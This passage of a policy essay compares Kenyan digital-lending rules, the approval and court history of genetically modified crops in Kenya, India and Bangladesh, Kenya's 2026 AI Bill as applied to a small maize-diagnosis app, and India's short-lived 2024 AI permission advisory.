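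More lending doesn't necessarily help borrowers. Sacco Review's *Majority of Kenyans borrowing Ksh 1,000 or less default on loans* reports that bad debts made up 83% of digital loans of 1,000 shillings or less in June 2025, and concludes that eight in ten of these borrowers fail to repay.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a repaid loan leaves a lender's books while an unpaid one can stay there for a long time. Suppose a lender makes 100 equal one-month loans every month, 10 go unpaid, and it keeps each bad debt on its books for a year. At any time it has 100 current loans and 120 bad ones, so bad debts make up about 55% of the total even though only one loan in ten defaults. The true default rate for tiny loans could still be high, and the ban on reporting such small debts may have weakened the reason to repay them.

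The most important question is whether abuse has become less common, and the central bank has not published complaint figures that would show this. It reports better compliance, but it is judging its own work. Because the directory gives the date of each licence, researchers could compare complaints about lenders before and after licensing with complaints about lenders still waiting for a licence. This would measure the effect of the licence rather than the ban on shaming, which already applies to lenders that are waiting.

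A draft from the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) would extend regulation to credit businesses in general, except deposit-takers and those that other laws already regulate.

### When a regulator can afford to wait

M-Pesa's history supports waiting to write a general law, provided that regulators supervise the product in the meantime. The central bank checked M-Pesa first, limited how much any customer could lose and received monthly figures. When it wrote full rules in 2014, it had seven years of experience to draw on. Loan apps sent it no reports and faced no limits on the harm they could cause, so it learned of the harm from the complaints of people who had already suffered it. A ban on messaging borrowers' contacts would not have required a long study and would have cost honest lenders very little.

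Early action can also go wrong. As a precaution, Nigeria barred telephone companies from offering mobile money, which removed the benefits along with the risks. Kenya's safeguards addressed particular dangers, such as a company spending its customers' money, without restricting which types of company could offer the service.

An AI regulator could copy much of this by letting a tool start with a limited number of users and requiring regular reports, as some regulatory sandboxes do. But payments are especially easy to monitor, because a sender usually finds out within minutes whether the money has arrived. Monthly user counts would reveal little about a clinical assistant, so the regulator would need reports on what happened to patients, based for example on follow-up calls like those in the Nairobi trials. A small developer would need help to pay for this.

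## Genetically modified crops in Africa and South Asia

Bangladesh allowed farmers to grow an insect-resistant aubergine that India blocked, which is about the closest thing available to a controlled comparison of prior approval. Farmers in Bangladesh who grew the crop harvested about 50% more and spent much less on pesticide. In India and Kenya, regulators cleared modified crops, and then a minister or a court stopped them.

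### What the precautionary clause allows

Many national rules follow the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), a treaty on living modified organisms, such as seeds, that cross borders. The importing country must receive notice before an exporter first sends a modified seed for planting, and then has 270 days to decide whether to allow the import. Days spent waiting for more information from the exporter don't count.

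The precautionary clause in Article 10 of the Cartagena Protocol lets a country refuse or restrict imports of a genetically modified organism even when scientists know too little to say how much it might harm biodiversity or human health. The clause does not require caution, so two countries can reach different decisions on the same evidence and both comply. A country that misses the deadline for a decision has not consented, so the seed still cannot be imported.

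National laws set the steps for approving a genetically modified crop. Researchers first grow it in a laboratory or greenhouse, then in confined field trials, where they keep its pollen and seed from spreading. If the results are good, they apply to release it for open planting and commercial sale. In many countries, a minister or the cabinet makes the final decision.

These steps take years, but regulators aren't responsible for all of that time. South Africa began field trials in 1989 and approved its first modified maize in 1998. *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler, Smart and colleagues, 2017) reports that seed companies needed about nine years to find and multiply suitable varieties, which is normal in plant breeding.

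Uganda's public agricultural research organisation applied in 2000 to test insect-resistant cotton and maize, but the national science council refused, partly because the country had no biosafety policy. Several African governments have taken the treaty to mean that they need a biosafety law before they can approve any crop. Uganda's parliament passed a biosafety bill in 2017 and again in 2018, but President Yoweri Museveni returned it to parliament both times.

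### One aubergine, two decisions

The main pest of aubergine, or brinjal, in South Asia is a caterpillar that tunnels into the fruit, where sprays can't easily reach it. The Indian seed company Mahyco added a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), so that the plant makes a protein that kills the caterpillar.

India's regulator, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, cleared Bt brinjal in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public hearings in seven cities and halted the release in February 2010. He cited disagreement among scientists, opposition from state governments and the many native varieties that the crop might affect. The halt was to last indefinitely, until independent studies satisfied both scientists and the public, a condition that a company cannot budget for as it would for a laboratory test.

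Bangladesh approved four varieties in October 2013. The Bangladesh Agricultural Research Institute, a public body, had bred them using Mahyco's gene, and farmers could save the seed for the next season.

*The Impacts of GM Foods* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of the crop with about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages in north-western Bangladesh. Farmers in a randomly chosen half of the villages received Bt seedlings. The others received the same variety without the gene, so a better variety can't explain the difference between the groups.

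Farmers growing Bt eggplant harvested 3,564 kilograms more per hectare, an increase of 51%, partly because they threw away fewer damaged fruits. They also spent 37.5% less on pesticide, a saving of $85 per hectare. An earlier version, *Economic and health impacts of genetically modified eggplant*, put the saving at 47%. It also reported that farmers cut their use of environmentally harmful pesticides by 82% and their use of pesticides harmful to farmers' health by 23%.

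*Impacts of Bt Brinjal (Eggplant) Technology in Bangladesh* (2019) reports that the institute that bred the varieties collaborated on the project. Random assignment still makes the main results fairly convincing. The trial covered only one growing season, too short to see whether the caterpillar would become resistant. If most farmers grew the crop, prices would probably fall and some of the benefit would pass to shoppers.

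Indian farmers probably lost a good deal. If they had planted 100,000 hectares and done as well as the Bangladeshi farmers, they would have harvested 356,000 more tonnes a year and saved $8.5 million on pesticide. The trial did not measure effects on long-term health or native plants, which were among the minister's worries. A pause to study these effects was easier to defend in 2010 than it is now, because Bangladesh has since grown the crop for years and Indian researchers could have studied it there.

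### What a year's delay costs

Wesseler and colleagues estimated the cost of delaying three other crops: insect-resistant maize in Kenya, disease-resistant cooking banana in Uganda, and insect-resistant cowpea (a protein-rich bean) in West Africa. They added the gains to farmers and consumers to the value of reducing stunting (inadequate growth in children caused by poor food or health).

| Crop | Cost of a one-year delay | Cost of a ten-year delay |
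|---|---|---|
| Maize in Kenya | $22 million to $50 million | $184 million to $419 million |
| Banana in Uganda | $57 million to $97 million | $479 million to $819 million |
| Cowpea in Nigeria | $33 million to $47 million | $279 million to $392 million |

The figures fit a simple formula:

cost of delay = V × (1 − e^(−rT))

V is the present value of all the crop's future benefits, r is the yearly discount rate and T is the delay in years. At the study's rate of 4%, a one-year delay costs 3.9% of V and a ten-year delay costs 33%. The results therefore depend mostly on the forecast of V. Wesseler and colleagues took the expected yield gains from earlier studies and assumed that adoption would level off at 40% after 20 years.

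The two ends of each range come from different assumptions about stunting. The high end assumes that a crop supplying an extra 10% of the calories people need reduces stunting by 10%. The low end uses a statistical estimate by Smith and Haddad, under which the effect in Kenya and Uganda is about a tenth as large. The low end seems more plausible, because illness and poor diets also stunt children, and a family may sell the extra maize.

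Estimates of deaths vary even more. Wesseler and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay in Nigeria would cause between 100 and 3,000 deaths, depending on how many farmers adopt the cowpea, how quickly they adopt it and how much the extra food reduces malnutrition. These estimates are reason enough to take delay seriously, but a thirtyfold range is too wide to weigh against a particular safety risk.

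The study also estimated how much harm a government would have to fear before waiting made sense. Waiting has some value when a decision is hard to reverse and more information is expected. Under the main assumptions, feared harms worth about 68 cents for every dollar of benefit would justify a delay. For Kenya's maize, with total benefits of up to about $1.27 billion, that means roughly $860 million of harm. The model treats only the harms as uncertain, so doubts about the benefits would be a further reason to wait.

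Nigeria approved the cowpea in 2019, two years later than its developers had hoped. At the study's rates, a two-year delay would cost $65 million to $91 million. Regulators can't fairly be blamed for the whole delay, since crop development often runs late.

Slow seed supply can reduce a crop's returns almost as much as slow approval. *Opportunities for Orphan Crops* modelled a disease-resistant cassava in Uganda and found that a five-year delay in research or approval cut the rate of return from 98% to 36%. A five-year delay in farmers' adoption, for example because seed was scarce, cut it to 46%.

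### Kenya's ban and the courts

Kenya passed a Biosafety Act in 2009, and its biosafety authority had written four sets of regulations by 2012. Despite these rules, the cabinet then banned imports and open planting of genetically modified crops. A French study had recently reported tumours in rats fed modified maize, although the journal retracted it a year later. A government taskforce reported in 2014, but the government never published its findings.

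The table draws mainly on Kenya's Court of Appeal's *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General* (2025), which sets out the history of the dispute.

| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Cabinet | Banned imports and open planting |
| October 2022 | Cabinet | Lifted the ban during a drought |
| December 2022 | High Court | Extended a temporary block on lifting the ban, citing the precautionary principle |
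| October 2023 | Environment and Land Court | Found Kenya's safety rules adequate |
| November 2024 | High Court | Threw out the remaining cases because another court had already decided the matter |
| March 2025 | Court of Appeal | Blocked further steps towards imports or planting until it decides an appeal |

Kenya's government won only a partial victory in *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General* (2023). The Environment and Land Court required an environmental impact assessment licence before anyone could release modified maize.

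In 2025, the appeal judges ordered a hearing for later that year, without deciding whether modified food was safe. They reasoned that modified crops would be extremely difficult to remove once farmers had planted them, and noted that the government side did not dispute this. They thought it was worth waiting "a couple of months" for the hearing.

Eighteen months later, imports were still blocked. In September 2026, the agricultural economist Wandile Sihlobo wrote in allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026) that drought might force Kenya to import two million of the four million tonnes of maize it needs. Kenyans eat white maize, which few countries grow in large amounts. South Africa had more than three million tonnes to export, but it grows genetically modified varieties. Kenya does have a shortage, though Sihlobo is a South African agricultural envoy and so has an interest in the sale.

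The judges' reasoning is much stronger for planting than for food imports. Imported whole grain can spread its genes if it ends up in a field, but milling it into flour prevents this. If the court had allowed imports on the condition that millers ground the grain at the port, Kenya could have bought more food without much risk of spreading the genes. This exception would not have addressed objections about health or public consultation.

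Kenya's biosafety authority has continued to make decisions. In May 2026, it decided that a gene-edited banana did not count as a genetically modified organism because it contained no foreign genetic material, which opened the way to field trials, according to CGIAR's *Kenya Clears Path for Field Trials of Gene-Edited Banana* (2026). In July, it told border officials not to release genetically modified plants, animals, microorganisms or animal vaccines without its clearance, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. In a separate case challenging the Biosafety Act itself, a court in Kisumu in 2025 halted the commercial release of insect-resistant maize until it rules.

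### Who gets through

Approval is expensive enough to favour large companies. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed six large seed companies for the industry's trade body, CropLife International. Bringing a new modified trait to market cost them $136 million on average, including $35 million to meet regulatory requirements. These figures cover approvals in several major markets, so a single approval in Africa should cost much less.

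Even so, the fixed cost matters far more for a minor crop. A cost of $35 million comes to $3.50 per hectare when spread over 10 million hectares of maize, but $700 per hectare over 50,000 hectares of aubergine, or about eight years of the pesticide savings in Bangladesh.

Four companies (Bayer, Corteva, Syngenta and BASF) sell about half of the world's commercial seed. Mergers and patents helped concentrate the market, so regulation is not the only cause. Public institutes have a larger role in the crops discussed here, though they often use a company's gene.

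| Crop | Main developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maize in South Africa | Seed companies | On sale since 1998 |
| Aubergine in India | Mahyco | Cleared in 2009, halted in 2010 |
| Aubergine in Bangladesh | Public institute, with Mahyco's gene | Approved in 2013 |
| Cowpea in Nigeria | Public institutes, with Monsanto and others | Approved in 2019 |
| Maize in Kenya | Public institutes, with Monsanto and others | Approved, then held up in court |
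| Banana in Uganda | Public institutes | Field trials from 2007, still unreleased in 2017 |

No independent start-up appears in the table. The public institutes had donors or large partners to help them through years of trials. Even with that support, Kenyan farmers have been able to plant only one modified crop, insect-resistant cotton, according to AgWeb's *Delayed Planting of Genetically Modified Crops in Kenya is Costly*, an opinion article in favour of the technology. The government has also approved a disease-resistant potato, but the court cases have held it up along with the maize.

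### The critics' case

Critics fear that farmers will come to depend on companies for seed and could face legal claims if patented genes spread into their fields. Bangladesh avoided much of this problem by using public varieties. Leny (2026) points out in *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* that multinationals already have considerable influence in Kenya through ordinary hybrid seed. Keeping modified crops out therefore doesn't make farmers there independent.

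Some of the same campaigners oppose strict rules on farmers' own seed. Greenpeace Africa praised the 2025 import ruling and looked forward to a challenge to Kenya's seed law. In November 2025, according to Leny, the High Court struck down compulsory certification of all seed and the criminal penalties for trading uncertified varieties. These positions are consistent if modified seed is riskier than traditional seed, but the campaigners evidently recognise that certification can shut out small producers.

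There are also good reasons to doubt large yield claims. A Bt gene protects a crop from certain insects, so it helps most where those insects do the most damage. Insects damage aubergine badly, so the 51% gain in Bangladesh is weak evidence of a similar gain in maize. Critics in Kenya blame low maize yields mainly on poor soil and too little fertiliser. For Kenya, Wesseler and colleagues used a forecast gain of 0.06 to 0.3 tonnes per hectare, worth $10 to $55. At the low end, a modest increase in the price of seed could eliminate the profit.

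Pests can also become resistant to Bt crops. By 2007, researchers in South Africa had found stem borers that survived on Bt maize, and pink bollworm in India later became resistant to Bt cotton. Farmers can slow this down by planting some non-Bt maize or cotton nearby, so that resistant insects breed with susceptible ones, but this is hard for a farmer with only one hectare. A gene that works for only ten years is worth much less than a permanent one, and approving it a year earlier is also worth much less.

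The threat to biodiversity is harder to measure. Pollen from modified maize can reach a neighbour's traditional variety, and the neighbour may not know until much later. Whether this does ecological harm depends on the gene and the local plants, but a farmer who wanted to keep an unmodified variety is worse off either way.

The complaint about consent seems stronger than the one about food safety. Leny reports that major scientific and regulatory bodies generally consider the modified foods now on sale safe to eat, though a minority of researchers disagree. But Kenya's cabinet cited a taskforce's recommendations when it lifted the ban, and the 2014 taskforce's report was still secret. Down To Earth's *Kenya's High Court dismisses anti-GMO cases* describes complaints that the government had not consulted the public. Publishing the report and holding hearings before the decision would have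 taken far less time than the nearly four years in court.

### Crops and software

Genetically modified crops justify more caution than most software because they can reproduce and spread. The developer of a crop-advice app can switch it off the same day a fault is found, if it runs on the developer's own servers. There is therefore less reason to delay the app than a crop while waiting for more information, and a small supervised launch of the app may be the only way to get that information.

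Some AI deployments are also hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded, and switching off an app won't restore a harvest that its advice has ruined. Some crops can be withdrawn in practice. Burkina Faso's cotton companies controlled the seed supply, so they were able to begin giving up Bt cotton around 2016, when they found its fibres too short.

Software could just as easily face a political veto after technical review. A developer can answer a regulator's question with a test result, but no test result would have guaranteed Mahyco the minister's agreement. A large company can absorb such a loss and sell other products elsewhere, but a small developer with only one product may decide before starting that the risk is too great, even if it expects to pass every test.

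## Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026

Kenya's AI bill would let most private developers assess their own products and launch them without prior approval. As written, this is less demanding than the approval rules for medicines and modified crops. But the bill leaves many duties undefined, and one of them seems to require records that a small developer may have no way to get. The Senate committee predicted that the rules would drive out local developers. It may be right, but nobody seems to have estimated what compliance would cost.

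### What the bill requires

Senator Karen Nyamu's bill was published on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April. The Senate's digest, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026), summarises the bill, and the law firm Oraro reproduces its clauses with comments.

A new AI Commissioner would classify systems as posing unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. The bill would ban those posing unacceptable risk. The high-risk class covers systems used in critical sectors, including health care, agriculture, education, finance, security, employment and public administration.

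The main duties fall on providers, who make a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. Before deploying a high-risk system, they must assess its risks and its effects on human rights, and take steps to reduce the risks. They must be able to explain and trace its decisions, and keep records for at least five years. Providers must also send the commissioner a yearly compliance report. If a system of any class is likely to affect employment, its provider or deployer must also assess that effect.

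These are pre-deployment assessments and disclosure requirements. The bill has no general licensing requirement, and a private developer does not need the commissioner to approve an assessment before launch. An understaffed commissioner therefore couldn't keep a private product off the market just by failing to reply.

Public bodies face a stricter rule, because the commissioner must review the assessments for any system they use. The clause sets no deadline for the review and doesn't make clear whether it has to come before deployment. A cautious county government would probably wait for the review, so a developer selling to public clinics could face something close to prior approval.

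Some press accounts make the bill sound stricter. HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) describes an AI Authority, mandatory registration and annual impact assessments. Ngugi also reports an AI Authority, and fines based on turnover. None of these provisions is in the digest. The commissioner would keep a public register of high-risk systems, but the bill doesn't require registration before launch. The criminal fines have fixed limits. The commissioner could also impose administrative fines under later regulations, and those could in principle depend on turnover.

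### Who would face prison

Anyone who deployed a high-risk system without the required risk assessment could face a fine of up to five million shillings (about $38,000), up to two years in prison, or both. Skipping a workforce assessment would carry the same maximum penalties. Failing to disclose what a system does could bring a fine of up to one million shillings, up to six months in prison, or both.

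If a company commits an offence, any director or officer who knew about it and did not exercise due diligence is also guilty. In a three-person company, all three will usually know what the others are doing, whereas a director of a multinational could more easily claim ignorance.

The committee thought these penalties were too high, while Oraro called them reasonable and proportionate. Nyamu wanted them raised because five million shillings is very little money to a big company (Kiplimo, 2026, *Sh5m is too little! Nyamu pushes for tougher penalties on AI abuse*). The committee and Nyamu both have a point, because a fine that could close a start-up would hardly affect a multinational. A fixed limit can't suit both kinds of company, but one based on turnover would partly address both complaints.

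The penalty clause also contains mistakes. Clause 35 lists the offences but attaches the punishments to offences under section 34, which only requires public bodies to obey the law. The workforce offence cites section 32, although the duty is in clause 33. A court might overlook these mistakes, but a criminal law should be clearer about what it punishes.

### A maize app, clause by clause

Suppose three people in western Kenya want to help farmers identify maize diseases from phone photographs. They download an open image model, which anyone may use and modify, and train it further on 6,000 labelled photographs of local maize leaves. They then release it as an app under their own name, which makes them its provider.

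| Clause | Duty | Can the team meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Know the app's risk class | Probably high risk, as it is for agriculture, but the criteria await regulations |
| 26(1)(a) | Assess and reduce risks before launch | Yes, though the forms and timelines await regulations |
| 26(1)(b) | Assess effects on human rights before launch | Yes, with the same uncertainty about forms |
| 26(1)(c) | Make decisions transparent, traceable and explainable | Partly, since only the original maker knows how its model learned |
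| 26(1)(d) | Keep records of inputs, training data, outputs and performance | Yes for its own data, but not for the original model's |
| 26(1)(e) | Follow the Data Protection Act | Yes |
| 26(1)(f) | Make the app robust, accurate and secure | It can test the app, but the bill sets no pass mark |
| 28(1) | Tell users about the app's purpose, limits, automation and bias | Yes |
| 28(3) | Report on compliance every year | Yes, once regulations set the format |
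| 33 | Assess effects on jobs, if the app is likely to have any | Unclear whether this applies |

A careful team would do much of this anyway, because a wrong diagnosis could lead a farmer to buy useless pesticide or pull up healthy plants. The team could test the app on photographs taken in several counties and on cheap phones, and tell farmers to consult an agricultural adviser when the result is uncertain. A single screen in Swahili could cover most of the disclosure duty.

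Storing the app's own records should also be cheap. If 20,000 farmers each sent ten photographs a year, at two megabytes each, the team would have two terabytes after five years, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But an app that works offline would never send the team those photographs, so farmers would have to pay for data to upload them solely for the team's records. The commissioner could avoid this by accepting a sample.

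The workforce clause is harder to interpret. If the app makes agricultural advisers more productive, a county might hire fewer of them, or it might send the same number to more farms. If the clause applies, the team must also work with government agencies on measures such as retraining programmes, which three people could hardly organise. Since advisers are already scarce, the team could reasonably conclude that the app won't eliminate jobs, but it would risk prosecution if the commissioner disagreed.

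The bill might impose duties even on the farmers. Its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A farmer who grows maize to sell is using the app professionally, so the bill, read literally, would require that farmer to complete a risk assessment before photographing a leaf. No sensible commissioner would enforce this, and exempting people who only use a finished product would remove the problem.

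### Records that only the original maker holds

Ngugi (2026) points out in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens* that many Kenyan developers adapt models built elsewhere. They may have no way to find out what data the original maker used. Ngugi objects that the bill makes it a crime for developers not to produce records they cannot get.

The objection is only partly right. Clause 35 does not list missing training records as an offence, but the commissioner could demand the records and might treat a failure to supply them as obstruction, which carries up to six months in prison. "Training datasets" may also mean only the data the team itself used, which is the 6,000 photographs. Because the commissioner is not yet in office, the team would have to guess which reading he or she would choose.

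Some makers of open models describe their training data in detail, while others release little beyond the model itself. A strict reading of the bill would give the team a reason to choose a well-documented model, even if another recognised diseased leaves better.

Latif (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Nairobi, thinks the bill puts the burden on the wrong party. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, Latif gives the example of a hospital whose diagnostic tool depends on a model trained in the United States. If an error by the tool injures a patient, the bill holds the Kenyan company that deployed it responsible. The model's maker has no obligations to Kenya, even though its choices may have caused the error.

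Latif wants Kenya to place duties on foreign makers too, and cites the European Union and South Korea as examples. This could work with a company that earns money in Kenya. It might backfire with a company that gives its model away, because the company could stop offering it to Kenyans. The maize team would then lose the model it depends on. Drug companies neglected small African markets for a similar reason.

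A simpler rule would limit the record-keeping duty to data that developers used themselves or received from the maker, and require a test of the finished app on local photographs. The test would probably show more about how well the app works in Kenya than a list of the original images. Researchers in South Africa identified the weakest tuberculosis software by running it on local X-rays, not by inspecting its training data.

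### Rules that nobody has written yet

The bill would leave much to regulations, including how to classify systems, what an assessment must contain and what fees developers would pay. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) tells businesses that agriculture and health care would likely count as high-risk, but that regulations would settle the details.

The bill defines a high-risk system as one that poses significant risks "as prescribed by regulations". Until those regulations exist, there may be no high-risk systems in the legal sense. That would give developers time to prepare but leave the public without the bill's main protections. Latif notes that a person refused a mobile loan might have no right to an explanation under the bill until the government decides whether credit scoring is high-risk.

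The commissioner would also publish ethical guidelines. Oraro describes these as non-binding, yet clause 35 makes it an offence to breach them if bias, discrimination or harm results. Developers can't yet know what conduct this would make criminal. Oraro proposes that the government publish draft regulations for public comment. Publishing them alongside the bill would have been better still, because developers could then have estimated their costs.

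Developers might also have to deal with several regulators. The maize team would answer to both the AI Commissioner and the Data Protection Commissioner, and a lender that used AI would also answer to the central bank. The bill lets the AI Commissioner delegate powers to another regulator, but Latif finds no procedure for resolving conflicts between regulators. Mwanaspoti's *Why proposed law on AI is counterproductive* describes Kenya's digital regulation as already overburdened.

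Latif also doubts that the commissioner would have enough money, since the office would depend mainly on parliament and donations. With too few staff, the office might never read the assessments. Conscientious developers would still spend time writing them, but careless ones could copy an old assessment or submit none.

### What supporters want to fix

Supporters' best examples come from lending and hiring. Latif describes how Kenya's digital lenders use phone data and transaction history to decide who gets a loan and at what price. The central bank's licensing rules do not regulate how the lenders' software makes decisions. Someone could lose access to credit because of a postal address, which in Nairobi can roughly indicate income and race.

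Monyango makes a similar argument, citing *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit over hiring software. Monyango expects most financial uses of AI, including credit scoring and insurance underwriting, to count as high-risk, and thinks they should.

The courts were already hearing complaints about the lack of AI rules. On 6 February 2026, the High Court issued an order in response to an urgent petition, according to iAfrica. The petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights such as privacy and equality. The petition is evidence that some Kenyans considered the problem too serious to wait for a national policy, although an order on an urgent petition doesn't usually settle who is right.

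Kenyans already have some legal protection from automated decisions. Ngugi wrote in April that the Data Protection Act does not address decisions made by machines, but acknowledged in October that it offers some cover. The AI bill relies on the Act for the right to contest an automated decision and to have a person intervene. The bill would mainly add duties to assess systems in advance and explain them, as well as a specialised AI regulator.

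Latif points out that the bill would also not allow a person wrongly refused a loan to sue for damages. Most harm of this kind isn't a crime, so the victim would depend on the commissioner to act. The clause on challenging automated decisions places the duty to provide human review on the "user", which the bill defines to include the person affected by the decision. Read literally, the clause would require a rejected borrower to arrange the review.

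These examples make a good case for regulating lenders and employers, which have power over the people they assess, but a much weaker one for regulating a maize app that a farmer is free to ignore. Parliament could have started with finance and employment and applied only the disclosure duty to crop advice. Health care is a harder case. An early version of the clinical assistant used in Nairobi sometimes gave harmful advice, so it seems reasonable to require an assessment of such tools before use.

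### Why the committee said no

The public had until 5 May to comment, three days after the committee's report was due. By mid-October the committee had rejected the bill, citing its penalties and continuing duties. On 4 December, Whitehead reported the committee's recommendation that the Senate not proceed with the bill.

The full Senate does not appear to have acted on that advice. In August, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Kenya's parliament, listed the bill as awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote. Whitehead's December report still described only a recommendation. The bill is therefore at serious risk of failing, but it is still formally pending.

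Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, warns that under the bill, a student who uses AI to write code could face rules designed for billion-dollar companies. A student who does this for a personal project would not be a deployer under the bill. But a student who released a farming chatbot would be a provider with the same duties as a large company, because the bill has no exemption for small developers.

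The bill would create regulatory sandboxes, where developers test products under supervision, and would give priority to products that address national needs. The maize app might well qualify. A critic quoted by The Standard therefore goes too far in arguing that the bill does nothing to help Kenyans innovate. Still, a developer who broke a sandbox's conditions could face two years in prison, which could discourage experiments.

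*Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* (Gichana, 2026) calls the bill a comparatively hard approach at a time when other countries prefer flexible principles. That description is fair for the penalties but less so for the rules on launching a product, which leave most private developers to assess their own work.

### A forecast without a costing

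The bill never took effect, so the committee's prediction remains untested. The debate also lacked an estimate of costs; the Senate's digest, Oraro's commentary and EY's guide describe the duties but put no price on any of them. Nobody appears to have surveyed Kenyan developers on whether they would comply, move abroad or give up.

The committee's worry is plausible. If the paperwork took two months of one person's time each year, the three-person maize team would lose about 6% of its working time, while a company with 300 staff would lose about 0.06%. But two months is a guess. The work might take a week with a short standard form, or it could cost more than the team earns if it required a lawyer and an outside auditor.

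Kenya's digital lenders are still applying for licences, which is mild evidence against a mass exit. But lenders earn interest and can pass some of the cost on to borrowers. The makers of a free maize app have no such income, so they might give up much sooner.

The threat of prison may discourage people more than the paperwork does, and Parliament could reduce it fairly easily without giving up the assessments. It could limit criminal penalties to people who knowingly deploy a dangerous system or lie to the commissioner, and use warnings and small fines for incomplete paperwork. The committee could have recommended these changes, along with a narrower record-keeping duty, instead of asking the Senate to drop the whole bill.

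Kenya may well introduce another AI bill. In July, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the government was building its policy around a dedicated bill and tighter cybercrime law. According to EY, Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 forecasts a gradual move towards regulation. Before the next bill, the government could ask a dozen small teams to each complete a draft assessment for a real product and record the hours and fees. An independent reviewer could then check how many assessments had identified a serious fault. The exercise might take a couple of months and would give the Senate some evidence on how much time and money the duty requires and how useful it is.

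## India's 2024 permission advisory and Ghana's licensing bill

In March 2024, India's government told technology companies to get permission before offering under-tested AI models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later. Ghana has drafted a bill that would require a licence for almost any software business, but the bill has not reached Parliament. Neither case provides a measurement of how such rules affect useful AI tools. The most restrictive part of Ghana's draft would exclude any firm with a foreign shareholder, however safe its products, so any harm it caused shouldn't count against safety rules.

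### Two weeks of prior approval in India

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory requiring online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, platforms also had to label such models as fallible, warn users in a pop-up that answers could be wrong, and embed data in AI-generated content to make the content traceable. They had 15 days to report what they had done.

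Google's chatbot Gemini had recently answered a journalist's question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for IT, called the response malicious and said it broke the law. A general election was also approaching, and the advisory told platforms not to let their systems threaten the electoral process.

The election was a fair reason for concern, because people who missed the vote after a chatbot gave them the wrong date could not vote later. But the government was also proposing to approve chatbots shortly after one had embarrassed the prime minister. Officials judging whether a model was reliable could easily have treated unwelcome answers as false. An independent regulator would have been better placed to make that judgment.

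The advisory didn't define "under-tested" or "unreliable". Every language model sometimes makes false statements, so a cautious company might have concluded that any chatbot needed permission. Nachiappan adds in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that the advisory left unclear which platforms it covered, how the permission process would work and what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Chandrasekhar then said the requirement was mainly for "significant platforms" and that start-ups would not need permission, but the advisory's text made no such distinction. A small developer had to choose between following the official text and relying on a minister's remark, and a careful lawyer would probably have advised following the text.

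The advisory's legal basis was also doubtful. It was not legislation, and India's 2021 internet rules do not explicitly count AI models as either publishers or intermediaries, which carry other people's content. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) quotes a lawyer who said these definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI. A company might therefore have won a court challenge, but a start-up with only a few months' money could hardly have waited for the result.

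Start-ups warned that the rule could put them out of business before they had built a working product, and that large companies would find it easier to comply. Foreign technology firms also objected. Other critics compared the rule to the "licence raj", India's old system of permits for private business.

The Internet Governance Project also criticised the focus on large platforms. Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched shortly before the advisory, gave many false answers but attracted less attention than Gemini had. A wrong answer from a small company's chatbot is just as harmful to the person who relies on it, but a chatbot with few users does less harm in total, so it was reasonable for the government to begin with the largest platforms.

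### Did any company delay a launch?

Neither Nachiappan nor the Internet Governance Project names a product that a company delayed or cancelled because of the advisory. This is only weak evidence that no company did so, since companies seldom announce such decisions.

The ministry withdrew the requirement after 14 days, just before the first reports were due. A delay that short does little damage. It would cost each user about 19 cents in the earlier example of a health app worth $5 a year per user. But nobody knew on 1 March that the rule would last only two weeks, so a developer deciding whether to start work on an Indian product had to consider that it might be permanent.

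Nachiappan argues that regulatory confusion had not deterred companies from investing in Indian AI. But one of his main examples is a set of partnerships that the chip company Nvidia announced in September 2023, almost six months before the advisory. Those deals can't show how investors reacted to it, and they involved some of India's largest companies.

Researchers could compare when the same AI products launched in India and in similar countries, before and after March 2024. But the rule was so short-lived that they would have few launches to compare. They might learn more by interviewing developers who were planning a launch that month.

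### From permission to labels

The advisory of 15 March dropped the requirement for prior approval and let platforms offer under-tested models if they labelled the models as possibly unreliable. It also told companies to guard against deepfakes.

A label costs a developer very little, and no official has to read it before launch. But it protects users much less than a good check would, because a patient who reads that a chatbot's answers may be wrong still can't tell which ones are.

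Mohanty and Sahu report that the second advisory was still in force in November 2024. They interviewed 17 people, including officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, and held wider discussions, finding broad agreement that India did not yet need a comprehensive AI law. But not everyone trusted companies to regulate themselves. One scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that helps established companies.

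One official said that the first advisory reflected another agency's influence and was not the IT ministry's own idea. That would help explain why the ministry dropped it so quickly, although the official had an obvious reason to blame another agency.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the ministry published in November 2025, continued the lighter approach. They relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures and advised against a separate AI law for the time being.

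Because the permission rule was only an advisory, the ministry could withdraw it without going to parliament or the courts. Kenya's cabinet, by contrast, took ten years to lift its ban on modified crops. But the ministry could issue another advisory just as suddenly, so a developer in India can't be certain the requirement is gone for good.

### What Ghana's draft would require

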